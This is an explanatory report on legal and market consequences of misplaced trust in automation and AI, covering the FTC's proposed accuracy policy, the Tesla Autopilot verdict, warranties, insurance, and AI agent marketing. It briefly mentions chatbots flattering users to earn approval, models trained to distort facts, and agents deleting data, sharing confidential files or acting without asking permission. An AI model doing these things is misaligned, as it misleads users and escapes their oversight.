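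The FTC argues that when AI companies market their systems as tools for solving problems, they state or imply that the systems aim for the best output possible within the limits of technology and resources. Consumers come to expect accuracy and seldom check for it. According to Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*, the proposal cites a developer's finding that more than 90% of the time, people accept AI outputs without further fact-checking. The FTC reasons that a company that secretly trains its model to distort factual answers breaks an implied promise on which people rely.

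The FTC's main example is a political one, in which a developer might train a model to alter facts to correct what the developer considers "historical injustices". The FTC also argues that state laws can force companies to distort answers, and names Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act, which aims to prevent AI systems from discriminating. The agency thinks federal law should prevail where such a law conflicts with Section 5. In December 2025, President Trump had ordered the agency to address this question. The FTC (2026) quotes Ferguson as asking for evidence about "the subversion of AI systems for ideological ends".

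Two less prominent parts of the proposal relate more directly to overtrust. According to Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* (2026), hallucinations that result from real technical limits don't violate Section 5 by themselves, but claiming that a system makes fewer mistakes than it does could. The FTC also says a company can change what consumers expect by disclosing its system's other goals, but the disclosure has to be clear and persistent, and a general disclaimer probably wouldn't be enough.

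*Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, supports the proposal and argues that the integrity of AI systems has become a consumer-protection issue because people consult them about money, law and medicine.

Critics doubt that consumers were promised what the FTC describes. Sayyed points out that the FTC draws this promise from the slogans of several companies, including "Meet your thinking partner" and "Like an expert in your pocket", which would normally count as puffery. The FTC would need evidence for each company, such as surveys, that reasonable people understand its slogan as a promise of accuracy. Researchers have gathered such evidence for "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving", and could do the same for a chatbot's slogan.

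Sayyed accepts that a claim to replace a lawyer is specific enough to test. But the difference between "robot lawyer" and "expert in your pocket" is fairly small, and someone with a legal question might rely on either. Surveying people on what they would do after reading each phrase would be more useful than arguing about which one sounds more like a joke.

The 90% figure doesn't settle the question either. Sayyed objects that it may measure reliance, but not what people believe about how developers train their models. The figure also doesn't measure how much of this reliance is misplaced. For example, accepting a recipe without checking it is usually sensible, and most people who do so haven't overestimated the chatbot.

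The digital-rights group EFF (2026) asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal. It argues that the First Amendment doesn't allow a government agency to decide which AI outputs are accurate enough, that the FTC can't override state laws on its own authority, and that the proposal's vague wording would let officials put informal pressure on developers. Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026) compares the proposal with the FTC's 1978 plan to restrict television advertising of sugary food to children, after which Congress cut back the agency's powers.

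The free-speech objection is strongest for contested questions, such as how to describe a historical injustice, and weaker where an answer can be plainly wrong, as with a drug dose or an invented court case. Sayyed would limit the policy to verifiable claims, such as whether a system consulted the sources it said it had.

Sayyed also objects that the FTC applies its principle selectively. The proposal exempts refusals that prevent cyberattacks, although these also steer users away from what they wanted. If the FTC applied the principle to every undisclosed goal, the principle might also cover training for user approval, which can lead a chatbot to tell people they are right because such answers earn better ratings, whether or not they are accurate. But the FTC would have to show that the developer had made a deliberate choice, and OpenAI described the flattery in its GPT-4o update as unintended.

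The consultation closed on July 31, 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Policy statement addressing suppression of accuracy in artificial intelligence systems* (2026) lists the comments as still being processed. Even a final policy statement wouldn't have the force of a rule, and the FTC would have to prove each case separately.

### Cases about undisclosed limits

Some authorities have focused on what companies tell users about errors. Texas took the most specific action, in September 2024, against Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarises patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. The state's attorney general alleged that the figure was probably inaccurate and might have misled hospitals about the product's safety. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty, but agreed to explain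 what such figures mean and how it calculates them.

A claim like that is hard to substantiate. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1 in 100,000, a company would have to check about 300,000 representative summaries and find no severe hallucinations. The checkers would also have to be skilled enough to notice any that occurred. A hospital can't easily repeat this test, so it has to trust the company's figure or have its own staff keep checking the summaries.

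Italy's competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, opened a case against the Chinese developer DeepSeek in June 2025. It was concerned that DeepSeek didn't warn users clearly and immediately enough that its chatbot could produce false information. The authority closed the case in January 2026 without finding a violation, after DeepSeek made binding commitments to improve its warnings.

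DeepSeek attracted attention for an omission, not for publishing an implausible figure as Pieces did. The American test also covers omissions. Requiring a permanent notice makes it harder for a company to say nothing about errors and leave users to discover them, though users can't tell from the notice which answer is wrong.

The US advertising industry also reviews its own members' claims. In 2025, its National Advertising Division examined Microsoft's advertising for the AI assistant Copilot. Microsoft had said that up to 75% of users reported being more productive. The reviewers found that this showed users felt more productive, but not that they got more done, and recommended that Microsoft drop or change the claim.

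The division also thought that Microsoft's use of one name for several tools could confuse buyers. People might not realise that Business Chat, one of the tools sold as Copilot, needed manual steps to produce results that other versions could produce directly. The division recommended that Microsoft disclose such limitations clearly. It found support for some of Microsoft's other claims, including that Copilot could summarise large amounts of information.

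Microsoft disagreed with some of the conclusions but said it would follow the recommendations. The process is voluntary and carries no fines, although the division can refer a company to the FTC for refusing to cooperate. Its main advantage is that the division can examine a claim without waiting for evidence of serious harm.

### Who has been pursued

The companies that paid were mostly small, and many of the customers who lost money were small businesses or people trying to start one. Cox is a large media company, but it doesn't develop leading AI models. No leading AI developer appears to have paid a penalty to a consumer-protection authority for overstating how reliable its models are. Microsoft and DeepSeek came closest to a penalty, and both resolved the matter by changing what they told customers.

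The FTC has examined other risks from well-known companies' chatbots. It referred to the Department of Justice a complaint against Snap over My AI, a chatbot in the Snapchat app (FTC, 2025). The complaint concerned alleged harm to young users rather than a claim about accuracy.

One possible explanation is that the leading developers exaggerate less. They publish some unfavourable test results and usually include a notice that their chatbots can make mistakes. They also rely more on slogans, which are harder to disprove than Workado's claim of 98% accuracy. A regulator with few staff may also prefer a case it can settle quickly to one against a company that can afford to litigate for years, as Tesla did in California.

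The FTC's own priorities may also affect which cases it brings. Sayyed notes that, under the 1983 statement, the agency will look closely before acting on products that are cheap, frequently bought and easy to evaluate, because customers can stop buying from a dishonest seller. Many chatbots are cheap, and people use them every day. But Sayyed acknowledges that some outputs are harder to evaluate, and users have no reason to leave over an answer they can't check.

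Requiring companies to substantiate their claims can also encourage them to be vague. A developer that publishes an error rate must be able to support it, as Pieces had to, while one that promises "an expert in your pocket" may not face the same duty. Buyers would learn more from the error rate, even an imperfect one. Regulators could reduce the disadvantage to companies that publish error rates by agreeing on a standard way to measure errors and requiring every company that sells a product for medical or legal work to publish the result.

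## Who pays for misplaced trust in court, by warranty and by insurance

Regulators can stop a seller from exaggerating, but they seldom make the seller pay for the resulting harm. Courts can order it to pay, sometimes to bystanders who never bought the product. A seller can also agree in advance to cover losses by offering a warranty, and an insurer can charge for the risk before anything goes wrong. All of these could make exaggeration less profitable, but only if the cost falls on the company that exaggerated and not just on its customers.

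### A crash on Card Sound Road

The first federal jury verdict on a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot came in August 2025. The crash happened on April 25, 2019, on a two-lane rural road in Key Largo, Florida. *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, describes it in detail.

George McGee switched on Autopilot in his 2019 Model S. The system limited the car to 45 mph on that kind of road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62 mph. He then dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went straight through a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck the two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

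McGee told the emergency operator, "Oh my God, I wasn't looking." He later acknowledged that he could have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet away. At 62 mph, he would have had 11 seconds to react.

The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it didn't brake or warn McGee about any of them. Autopilot switched itself off with a visual alert 1.65 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 150 feet away. Tesla and the plaintiffs disagreed about whether McGee had disabled the automatic emergency braking by pressing the accelerator.

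Tesla's manual said the steering feature was only for highways and limited-access roads, but the software let drivers use it on roads like this one. In the three months McGee had owned the car, it had recorded 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving, including one on the final trip. After a strikeout he often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and carried on with Autopilot. Tesla recorded this misuse but did not significantly restrict his access.

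### What McGee believed and what the jury heard

McGee testified that he knew he had to stay in control and that the car wouldn't stop at stop signs, but that he expected it to stop for a parked car when Autopilot was on. Like many of the drivers in the AAA Foundation's experiment, he knew the basic rule but overestimated what the system would do in a particular situation.

It is much less clear that Tesla's advertising gave McGee this belief. In a partly staged 2016 video, Tesla told viewers that the person in the driver's seat "is only there for legal reasons". In 2017 Elon Musk predicted that owners would be able to sleep in their moving cars in about two years. The court found no evidence that McGee had come across either claim, and McGee didn't think Musk's statements had affected his decision to buy the car. He had probably watched videos online or on Tesla's website, including one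 of people driving a Tesla hands-free.

Before trial in *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc.*, Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida dismissed the plaintiffs' negligent misrepresentation claim. Only their claims of defective design and failure to warn went to the jury, according to a later order in the case.

The marketing still mattered because the plaintiffs also wanted punitive damages, which punish a defendant for serious misconduct. WSHB, a law firm that analysed the case from the defence side, says one of the trial's two main questions was whether Tesla's public statements justified punitive damages by suggesting that the system could do more than it safely could. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* predicted that jurors would hear about the 2016 video and Musk's claim that the cars had "superhuman sensors".

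Tesla later argued that the references to Musk had misled the jury, according to Electrek (2026). That objection is reasonable if only what McGee had heard matters, but one of Florida's tests for a defective design is whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. A company that advertises a more capable system raises those expectations, so it may be easier to sue even when the driver never saw the advertisement.

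### Should marketing shift the blame?

Carmakers generally argue that a driver who has to supervise a system at all times is fully responsible when it fails. In *Litigating Partial Autonomy*, law professor Cassandra Burke Robertson (2024) says this is probably wrong under existing law and also unfair. She argues that carmakers have worked hard to make the public trust automation, and that drivers who trust it too much can't always take over in time. She expects courts to hold the carmaker primarily liable in such cases, perhaps with a reduction for the driver's share of the fault.

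Robertson also applies the principle that liability should fall on whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. McGee could have prevented this crash at no cost by looking up. But a company that sells to hundreds of thousands of drivers can be sure that some of them will look down, and it can change the software for all of them at once. In McGee's case, Tesla didn't have to guess, because it had the record of his strikeouts.

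The jury split the blame, though less favourably to the driver than Robertson's argument would suggest. It found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%.

### What the verdict costs, and what a cap would leave

The jury returned its verdict on August 1, 2025, according to Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla’s “Nuclear” Verdict* (2025). The jury put the victims' losses at about $129 million, and Tesla's 33% share was $42.57 million. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that $19.5 million of Tesla's share was for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million.

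That amount would pay for about 205,000 years of Full Self-Driving at $99 a month. It is less than Tesla collects from its monthly subscribers in three months, and about 0.02% of the company's market value in October 2026.

Tesla could have settled the case for $60 million, according to Fortune (2025). Assuming it expected to pay either $243 million or nothing at trial, refusing made financial sense only if it put its chance of losing below about 25%. But it may have expected a much smaller award.

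Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby that supports Tesla in the case, lists the appeal as pending.

The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief supporting Tesla in July 2026, arguing that excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, they want the court to reverse the judgment or order a new trial. If the court upholds Tesla's liability, they want it to cancel the punitive damages, or at least limit them to three times the compensatory damages that Tesla itself owes.

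The dispute over the cap on punitive damages is mostly about which figure to triple. Bloom used the full $129 million, which would allow up to $387 million. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that only Tesla's share should be tripled. It points out that under Bloom's approach, a company that was 1% to blame for a $1 million loss would owe $10,000 in compensation but could face $3 million in punitive damages.

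| Result of the appeal | Punitive damages | Total Tesla would owe | Share of the harm that would have to lead to such an award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict stands | $200 million | $242.57 million | 25% |
| Cap of three times Tesla's share | $127.71 million | $170.28 million | 36% |
| Cap equal to Tesla's share | $42.57 million | $85.14 million | 72% |
| No punitive damages | None | $42.57 million | Not even 100% would be enough |

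The last column applies the proportions in each row to the seller in the earlier example, whose exaggeration earns it about 14.30 extra per sale and causes 30 worth of harm to bystanders. A seller that pays for 33% of the harm owes 9.90 per sale even if every victim sues and wins, so exaggeration is still profitable. If punitive damages add three times that amount, the seller owes 39.60 per sale when every victim wins, and honesty becomes more profitable once victims win compensation for 36% of the harm.

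The three-to-one cap would leave a substantial deterrent, but only if juries often awarded punitive damages, which are rare in Florida cases about defective cars.

### The case against the verdict

The plaintiffs argued that the Model S should have had three more safety features. One would have prevented drivers from using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, another would have used a camera to check that they were watching the road, and the third would have braked for obstacles outside the car's lane. The Chamber replies that none of these was standard in 2019. It adds that a car designed to brake for objects beside the road will sometimes brake needlessly, and the car behind may hit it.

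The Chamber also objects that Tesla needed these features only because it had included Autopilot, since nobody says every car needed them. By that reasoning, Tesla could have reduced its legal risk by selling a car without driver assistance. The Chamber says the verdict would be an "innovation tax" if it discouraged companies from offering features that save lives.

This is a serious objection to the braking feature. It is a weaker objection to the other two, because Cadillac's Super Cruise already used a camera to monitor the driver and worked only on mapped motorways. A company can also keep driver assistance and reduce its risk by restricting it to the roads named in the manual or describing it more modestly.

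Causation is a harder problem for the plaintiffs. Their own experts accepted that McGee might have reached for his phone even without Autopilot, and other drivers have run the same stop sign in cars that didn't have it. The jury had to decide how much the system contributed to his inattention, which nobody can observe directly.

In February 2025 a Florida appeals court gave Tesla's supporters a strong precedent by barring punitive damages in a lawsuit over another fatal crash in 2019, which killed the driver of a Model 3. Capriel (2025), in *Tesla Wins Punitive Damages Appeal In Fla. Fatal Crash Suit*, reports that the driver's widow failed to prove that Tesla probably knew its system would cause death or serious injury. The court considered Autopilot state of the art and noted that Tesla had repeatedly warned drivers against misusing it.

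The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which campaigns for limits on punitive damages, argues that a defendant should not have to pay them if it complied with industry standards, if it took steps to reduce the risk, or if someone else was mainly to blame. If the court allows any punitive damages, the foundation wants them to be no higher than compensatory damages.

If courts applied these limits strictly, punitive damages would be almost impossible in driver-assistance cases. The driver is nearly always partly to blame, because these systems require the driver to catch their mistakes. Industry standards also assign that duty to the driver, so a company can comply with the standards while its advertising encourages drivers to neglect the duty.

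### Why other sellers may learn little from it

Most similar lawsuits against Tesla have ended in dismissal or a settlement. One concerned Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez, who died in February 2023 when his Model S hit a fire truck at 70 mph on a California motorway. He had switched on Autopilot about 12 minutes earlier. The lawsuit alleged that Tesla's advertising had convinced him that the car "would drive itself".

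This case could have tested the link between marketing and overtrust more directly than Benavides did. The judge had already found the name "Autopilot" plausibly misleading and allowed claims based on Musk's statements to proceed. Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* reports that Tesla settled in September 2026, before a jury could hear the case. The terms are confidential.

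A settlement costs the seller money, so it can influence that seller's decisions. But rivals and insurers don't find out how much a misleading claim cost, and no court decides whether the claim misled anyone. Settling may well be the better choice for a family, because lawsuits can take a long time. The victims' case over the crash on Card Sound Road is still under appeal more than seven years later.

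Driver fault also limits what a seller has to pay. McGee's 67% share of the losses in Benavides came to about $86 million, and few drivers have close to that much money or insurance. He had settled with the plaintiffs before the trial.

Customers misled by a seller can have an even weaker claim than bystanders. In the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, the driver had been drinking and the jury found Tesla blameless, according to Marquette University Law School. Since 2023, Florida law has generally barred people from recovering damages if they were more than 50% to blame for their own injuries. If McGee were hurt in a crash today and a jury divided the blame the same way, he would get nothing, even if Tesla's marketing had caused his overtrust.

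Plaintiffs also depend on the seller for evidence, because the company usually has the best record of what the car and driver did. In Benavides, Electrek reports, Tesla told the plaintiffs that certain crash data didn't exist, but an outside researcher recovered it. Families without expert help might have accepted Tesla's answer. The judge then penalised the company for violations she called "willful" and "deliberate".

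Legislators can also change the rules. A Florida bill, SB 1616, would have limited the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems and allowed punitive damages only in narrow circumstances. It died in committee in March 2026, but its sponsor can introduce it again.

### Buyers who want their money back

Robertson recommends that customers also sue for fraud or breach of warranty when a carmaker overstates what its system can do. These claims involve small sums compared with claims over a death, but they can make a company consider the cost of exaggerating before anyone gets hurt.

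A group of Tesla buyers in California sued the company. The lead plaintiff paid an extra $8,000 for a package that included Full Self-Driving, allegedly because Tesla had said its cars already had the hardware to drive themselves. The court dismissed the warranty claims but let the fraud and negligence claims continue.

In August 2025 Judge Rita Lin allowed some of the buyers to sue together as a class. A post on law professor Rebecca Tushnet's blog, *class certification partly granted in Tesla self-driving case* (2025), summarises Lin's reasoning. To do so, the buyers had to show that practically all of them had been exposed to the same claim. Lin thought they had, because the statement about hardware was on Tesla's Autopilot page from October 2016 to August 2024. Tesla has no independent dealers and doesn't buy traditional advertising, so someone about to spend thousands of dollars on the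 package was very likely to read about it on the company's website.

Lin did not accept the same argument for Musk's prediction that a Tesla would soon drive itself across the country. Musk had made that prediction only a few times, and one of his posts about it drew around 300 reactions. Lin also left out many buyers who had agreed to settle disputes through private arbitration.

On October 16, 2026, a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, overturned her decision. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) and Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes* report that the panel found too many individual questions about what each buyer had seen before paying. The panel didn't decide whether the statement was false, and the lawsuit continues without the classes.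 The buyers have since asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the appeal, according to Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*.

The ruling matters most for losses of a few thousand dollars. A buyer needs expert witnesses to prove that a car's sensors could never support full autonomy, and those witnesses can easily cost more than the $8,000 at stake. California's small claims courts handle disputes of that size without lawyers, but each buyer has to bring a separate case. Suppose 10,000 people each paid $8,000 because of a false claim. A class that won full refunds would recover $80 million. If only 1% of the buyers sued individually and won, the seller would pay $800,000 and keep the other $79.2 million.

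The ruling may also reward companies for spreading a claim through many informal sources, because buyers can more easily prove they were exposed to a sentence on a product label than to an impression they gathered from social media posts, news reports and friends. California's DMV avoided this problem in its case over the same product names because it didn't have to identify any deceived customer.

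There is a good argument for the ruling too. A buyer who never saw the statement about hardware wasn't deceived by it, and some customers testified they had regarded it as "mere puffery". Everyone in the class also received a driver-assistance system that did something useful, so a full refund would overcompensate many of them. The Chamber of Commerce again supported Tesla and warned that classes like this one "threaten" higher costs for businesses and consumers. A company facing thousands of claims at once may settle even if it thinks it would win.

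### Promises to pay for mistakes

Buyers can judge a product's reliability from its warranty, without a court case, because a warranty costs a company more if its product fails more often. Suppose two companies sell automated bookkeeping software and offer to pay for its mistakes, which cost $20,000 each. Each year, the better program makes such a mistake for one customer in 1,000, and the worse program for ten in 1,000. The warranty therefore costs the better company $20 per customer a year and its rival $200. If customers will pay an extra $100 a year for the warranty, only the better company can profit by offering it.

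Customers may become careless once someone else pays for the mistakes. This would be a serious problem for Level 2 driver assistance, which is safe only if the driver keeps watching. A carmaker that promised to pay for every crash would give drivers another reason to relax. Such a promise makes more sense when the system is supposed to work without supervision.

Mercedes-Benz launched Drive Pilot, a Level 3 system, in Germany in 2022 and said it would accept responsibility for crashes that the system caused while in proper use. At launch, Drive Pilot worked only on certain motorways and at up to 60 km/h. German law also lets victims claim from the car's registered keeper, whose insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. The promise therefore mainly determined who would bear the cost in the end.

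In July 2025, the Chinese carmaker BYD made a similar promise for automated parking. It said it would cover losses in China from accidents the feature caused, and that owners could claim through its after-sales service instead of their own insurance. Parking accidents happen at low speed and mostly damage bodywork, so this promise costs far less than one covering motorway driving would.

Both companies limited their promises to conditions in which they were confident the system could drive safely without supervision. Tesla offers Full Self-Driving (Supervised) on a much wider range of roads but leaves responsibility with the driver. Buyers could get a fairly good idea of how much supervision each system needed by asking the company who would pay after a crash.

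No leading AI developer appears to offer a comparable promise about the accuracy of a general-purpose chatbot. Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all promised to defend certain business customers against copyright claims over their models' output. Developers largely control that risk through their choice of training data. The harm from a wrong answer depends much more on what the customer does with it, and the same mistake could be trivial in cooking but dangerous in medical care.

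Developers' standard terms usually discourage reliance on the output and limit the developer's liability. OpenAI's consumer terms of December 2024, for users outside Europe, state that users should not rely on the output as their only source of truth. They limit the company's liability to $100 or what the user paid in the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. Someone who paid $20 a month could recover at most $240, unless local law allowed more.

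Some sellers of customer-service software offer a weaker guarantee by charging only for results. Intercom charges 99 cents for each customer question that its AI agent, Fin, resolves. This fee gives Intercom a reason to make Fin useful, but Intercom also counts a question as resolved if the customer leaves without asking for more help. A customer who believes a wrong answer may do that, so Intercom can earn the same fee for a convincing mistake as for a correct answer.

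### What insurers will and won't cover

Businesses that use AI may have to pay for its mistakes themselves. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the chatbot on its website gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. The sum was only a few hundred dollars, but a business whose chatbot makes the same mistake with thousands of customers could owe far more.

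Insurers have begun to exclude AI-related claims from the ordinary liability policies that many businesses might expect to cover them. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions that let insurers refuse claims for injuries, damage or certain other losses arising from generative AI. In 2025 the insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion for some of its liability policies, which would apply to almost any use of AI.

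Insurers have good reasons to be cautious. They set prices from past claims, and few exist for systems that change every few months. They can usually cope with one large loss, but a fault in one model may harm thousands of customers on the same day.

An insurance exclusion can reduce overtrust by giving a business a reason to check its AI system more carefully or ask the developer for better evidence. But it doesn't make the developer pay, and if the business can't afford the loss, the victim may bear it.

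Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI errors. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, began offering policies backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London. It tests a customer's AI system first, and the policy can pay out if the system later performs much worse than in the test. For example, if a chatbot's answers went from 95% correct to 85%, the policy could cover the resulting losses. It wouldn't necessarily cover mistakes within the original 5% error rate, so the business would still have to watch for those.

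An insurer's tests of an AI system may be as valuable as the insurance itself. An insurer that will lose money if a system fails has more reason to find the system's weaknesses than the company selling it. If insurers published their test results, or charged more to cover unreliable systems, buyers could use the results or premiums to decide how much to trust each system.

Insurance premiums should also depend on how well people supervise the system. Suppose a business uses AI to process 10,000 invoices a year, the system gets 1% of them wrong, and each uncaught error costs $2,000. If employees catch 90% of the errors, the expected loss is $20,000 a year. If they come to trust the system and catch only half, it rises to $100,000. An insurer that ignored supervision would undercharge careless businesses and overcharge careful ones.

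Car insurers can measure some of this risk directly. In January 2026 the American insurer Lemonade announced that it would roughly halve its per-mile price for Teslas while Full Self-Driving was on. Lemonade will lose money if it has misjudged the risk, so its discount is better evidence of safety than an advertisement. But the discount applies to cars whose driver is supposed to be supervising, and it may encourage people to use the system more.

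Even when an insurer pays, the cost may not reach the developer that exaggerated. The insurer can try to recover the money from the developer, but it generally has no stronger claim than its policyholder had. If the policyholder accepted terms that limit the developer's liability to a year's fees, the insurer will usually face the same limit and have to recover the rest through higher premiums.

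## What the cases imply for claims about frontier AI and agents

The terms that limit AI developers' liability usually also make customers responsible for checking what a product does. The developers' sales pages, however, describe products that seem to need much less checking. This gap resembles the one between Tesla's product names and its manual, although a driver-assistance system does one job and an AI agent does many.

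### Sales pages and small print

In September 2026 OpenAI launched dots, AI agents for paying customers. According to *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese version of OpenAI's launch announcement, each dot has its own cloud computer, can connect to more than 4,000 apps and can work around the clock. In December OpenAI described them in *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* as "remarkably capable, proactive personal assistants that can take on ongoing responsibilities". In one of its examples, a dot finds that a television the customer bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the customer approves.

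Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), customers are responsible for everything a dot does on their behalf and for "providing oversight appropriate to the task and its potential consequences", which includes reviewing its actions and communications. This is reasonable advice, and OpenAI's launch announcement also covers permissions and approvals. But oversight uses up some of the time the agent was supposed to save. If a dot took 200 small actions overnight, spending 30 seconds checking each one would take its owner 100 minutes.

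Anthropic writes on its product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, that the model works on ambiguous problems for days and "questions and verifies its own work". In its *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), it tells individual subscribers not to rely on the product's outputs or actions "without independently confirming their accuracy". A subscriber may be unable to check a difficult physics calculation, and fewer subscribers can check the work as it gets harder. Anthropic limits its liability to $100 or six months of fees, whichever is greater. For someone paying $20 a month, the limit is $120, half of OpenAI's.

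Microsoft used a much blunter disclaimer, stating in its terms that "Copilot is for entertainment purposes only" and telling users not to rely on it for important advice, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft dismisses a trending Bing-era disclaimer*. The Next Web's *Microsoft calls Copilot ‘entertainment only’ while charging $30 a month for it* (2026) contrasted this with Microsoft's efforts to sell Copilot as an indispensable co-worker. The contrast is partly unfair because, as Office Watch's *Microsoft Calls Copilot “Entertainment Only” While Selling It as a Productivity Tool* points out, the clause covered individuals and not businesses. Microsoft said the wording no longer reflected how people used Copilot and needed updating, according to ITPro's *'That language is no longer reflective of how Copilot is used today'*.

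An outdated disclaimer also does some harm, because customers who learn that a company kept a warning long after it stopped being accurate have a good reason to ignore the next one.

### Which claims a buyer could test

Some product claims are specific enough to disprove, while others are probably puffery. The table's examples come from Anthropic's page for Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra*, OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) and Anthropic's *Working with Claude Fable 5 in Claude Cowork*. The judgements about each claim are not legal rulings.

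| Claim | Product | Can anyone test it? |
|---|---|---|
| "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" | GPT-6 Astra | Probably puffery, since no agreed scale exists for either quality |
| "powerful thought partner" | Claude Fable 5 | Probably puffery |
| Unintended outcomes "89% less often" than GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Yes, but OpenAI used an internal test |
| "verifies its own work" | Claude Fable 5.2 | Yes, by counting how many of its own errors it finds |
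| Agents "keep working even when you're not" | ChatGPT workspace agents | Yes, and it may be true however badly they work |

The 89% reduction is hard to interpret without GPT-5.6 Sol's error rate. If GPT-5.6 Sol produced an unintended outcome, such as deleting data or sharing a confidential document, in half of the test cases, Astra would still do so in 5.5% of them. If GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 2% of cases, Astra's rate would be 0.22%. A company might reasonably let an agent with the lower rate work alone in its files, but not one with the higher rate. OpenAI also chose unusually hard scenarios, so neither rate would predict how often Astra makes such errors in an ordinary office.

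The claim about workspace agents is like Cadillac's commercials, which accurately showed drivers clapping along to a song. The agents run in the cloud, so they can continue after an employee goes home, but a manager may take the claim to mean that nobody has to check on them.

Anthropic includes less flattering figures on its page for Claude Fable 5.2. The model scored 51.4% on a test of business workflows, slightly below the 53.9% of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, and 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, another test of knowledge work. A buyer who reaches the table has good reason to doubt that the model can handle everything alone. Anthropic did not have to publish a comparison that its product lost. OpenAI was more selective when it launched GPT-6 Astra, leaving out one of its own benchmarks of economically valuable work, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says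 the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*.

### Why almost anything can be an "agent"

Researchers don't agree on how autonomous a system must be to count as an agent. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a collection of definitions and tests, describes scales that measure autonomy by how well the system performs tasks, by the system's role when it works with a user, or by the user's role. A seller can therefore call a product an agent if the product meets one definition, even if it fails another, and a regulator would struggle to prove the label false.

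Some software companies take advantage of this by relabelling older automation, a practice known as agent washing. The research firm Gartner (2026) warned about it in supply chain planning software. By Gartner's standard, a truly autonomous system would generate plans, choose the best one and carry it out with no human involved. Most products couldn't do this in May 2026, and Gartner considered promises of it before 2027 overstated. Gartner sells advice to buyers, so it benefits from pointing out their confusion, but its standard is clear enough for them to apply. Such a standard is much easier to agree on for one kind of work than for agents in general.

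Like other AI washing, agent washing doesn't necessarily make people supervise a product too little. Automation that follows fixed rules may be more predictable than a real agent. The risk of overtrust is greater when a product can act alone but occasionally makes unexpected mistakes.

"Artificial general intelligence" (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work, is even harder to pin down. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). No test could refute a claim in that form, but it may still affect how carefully customers read the model's output.

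### Grading agents by the user's role

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes five levels that depend on what the user does. The last column of the table roughly compares these with the driving levels.

| Level | User's role | How the user is involved | Closest driving level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans the work and asks for help when needed | 1 |
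| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the work and can take over at any time | 2 |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives advice and preferences when the agent asks | None |
| 4 | Approver | Steps in when the agent is stuck or needs permission | 3 |
| 5 | Observer | Can watch and switch the agent off | 4 or 5 |

Feng and colleagues think the "copilot" metaphor suits Level 1, because such products act only when the user invokes them. They placed Operator, an early OpenAI agent that could use a web browser, at Level 2, though its name might suggest that the software was in control.

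Buyers would learn more from these levels than from the word "agent", but a high level doesn't imply ability the way a high driving level does. A carmaker that sells a Level 4 car claims that it can drive under the stated conditions without anyone watching, while a developer that sells a Level 5 agent claims only that it won't ask for help. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice separate from ability, so a developer could give a poor agent Level 5 autonomy by removing the approval button. Buyers should treat a high level as a reason to ask for more evidence.

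The grade also doesn't determine who is responsible for mistakes. A dot that asks permission for a refund behaves much like a Level 4 agent, but OpenAI's terms give its owner a broader duty of oversight. The owner is like the driver of a Level 2 car that handles almost every trip.

Feng and colleagues warn that disengaged users may approve an agent's actions without thinking, and that the agent may not recognise which actions are important enough to require permission. *Defining AI Agents* points out that even Level 1 agents carry a risk of overreliance, because a user who asks for every answer can still accept a wrong one.

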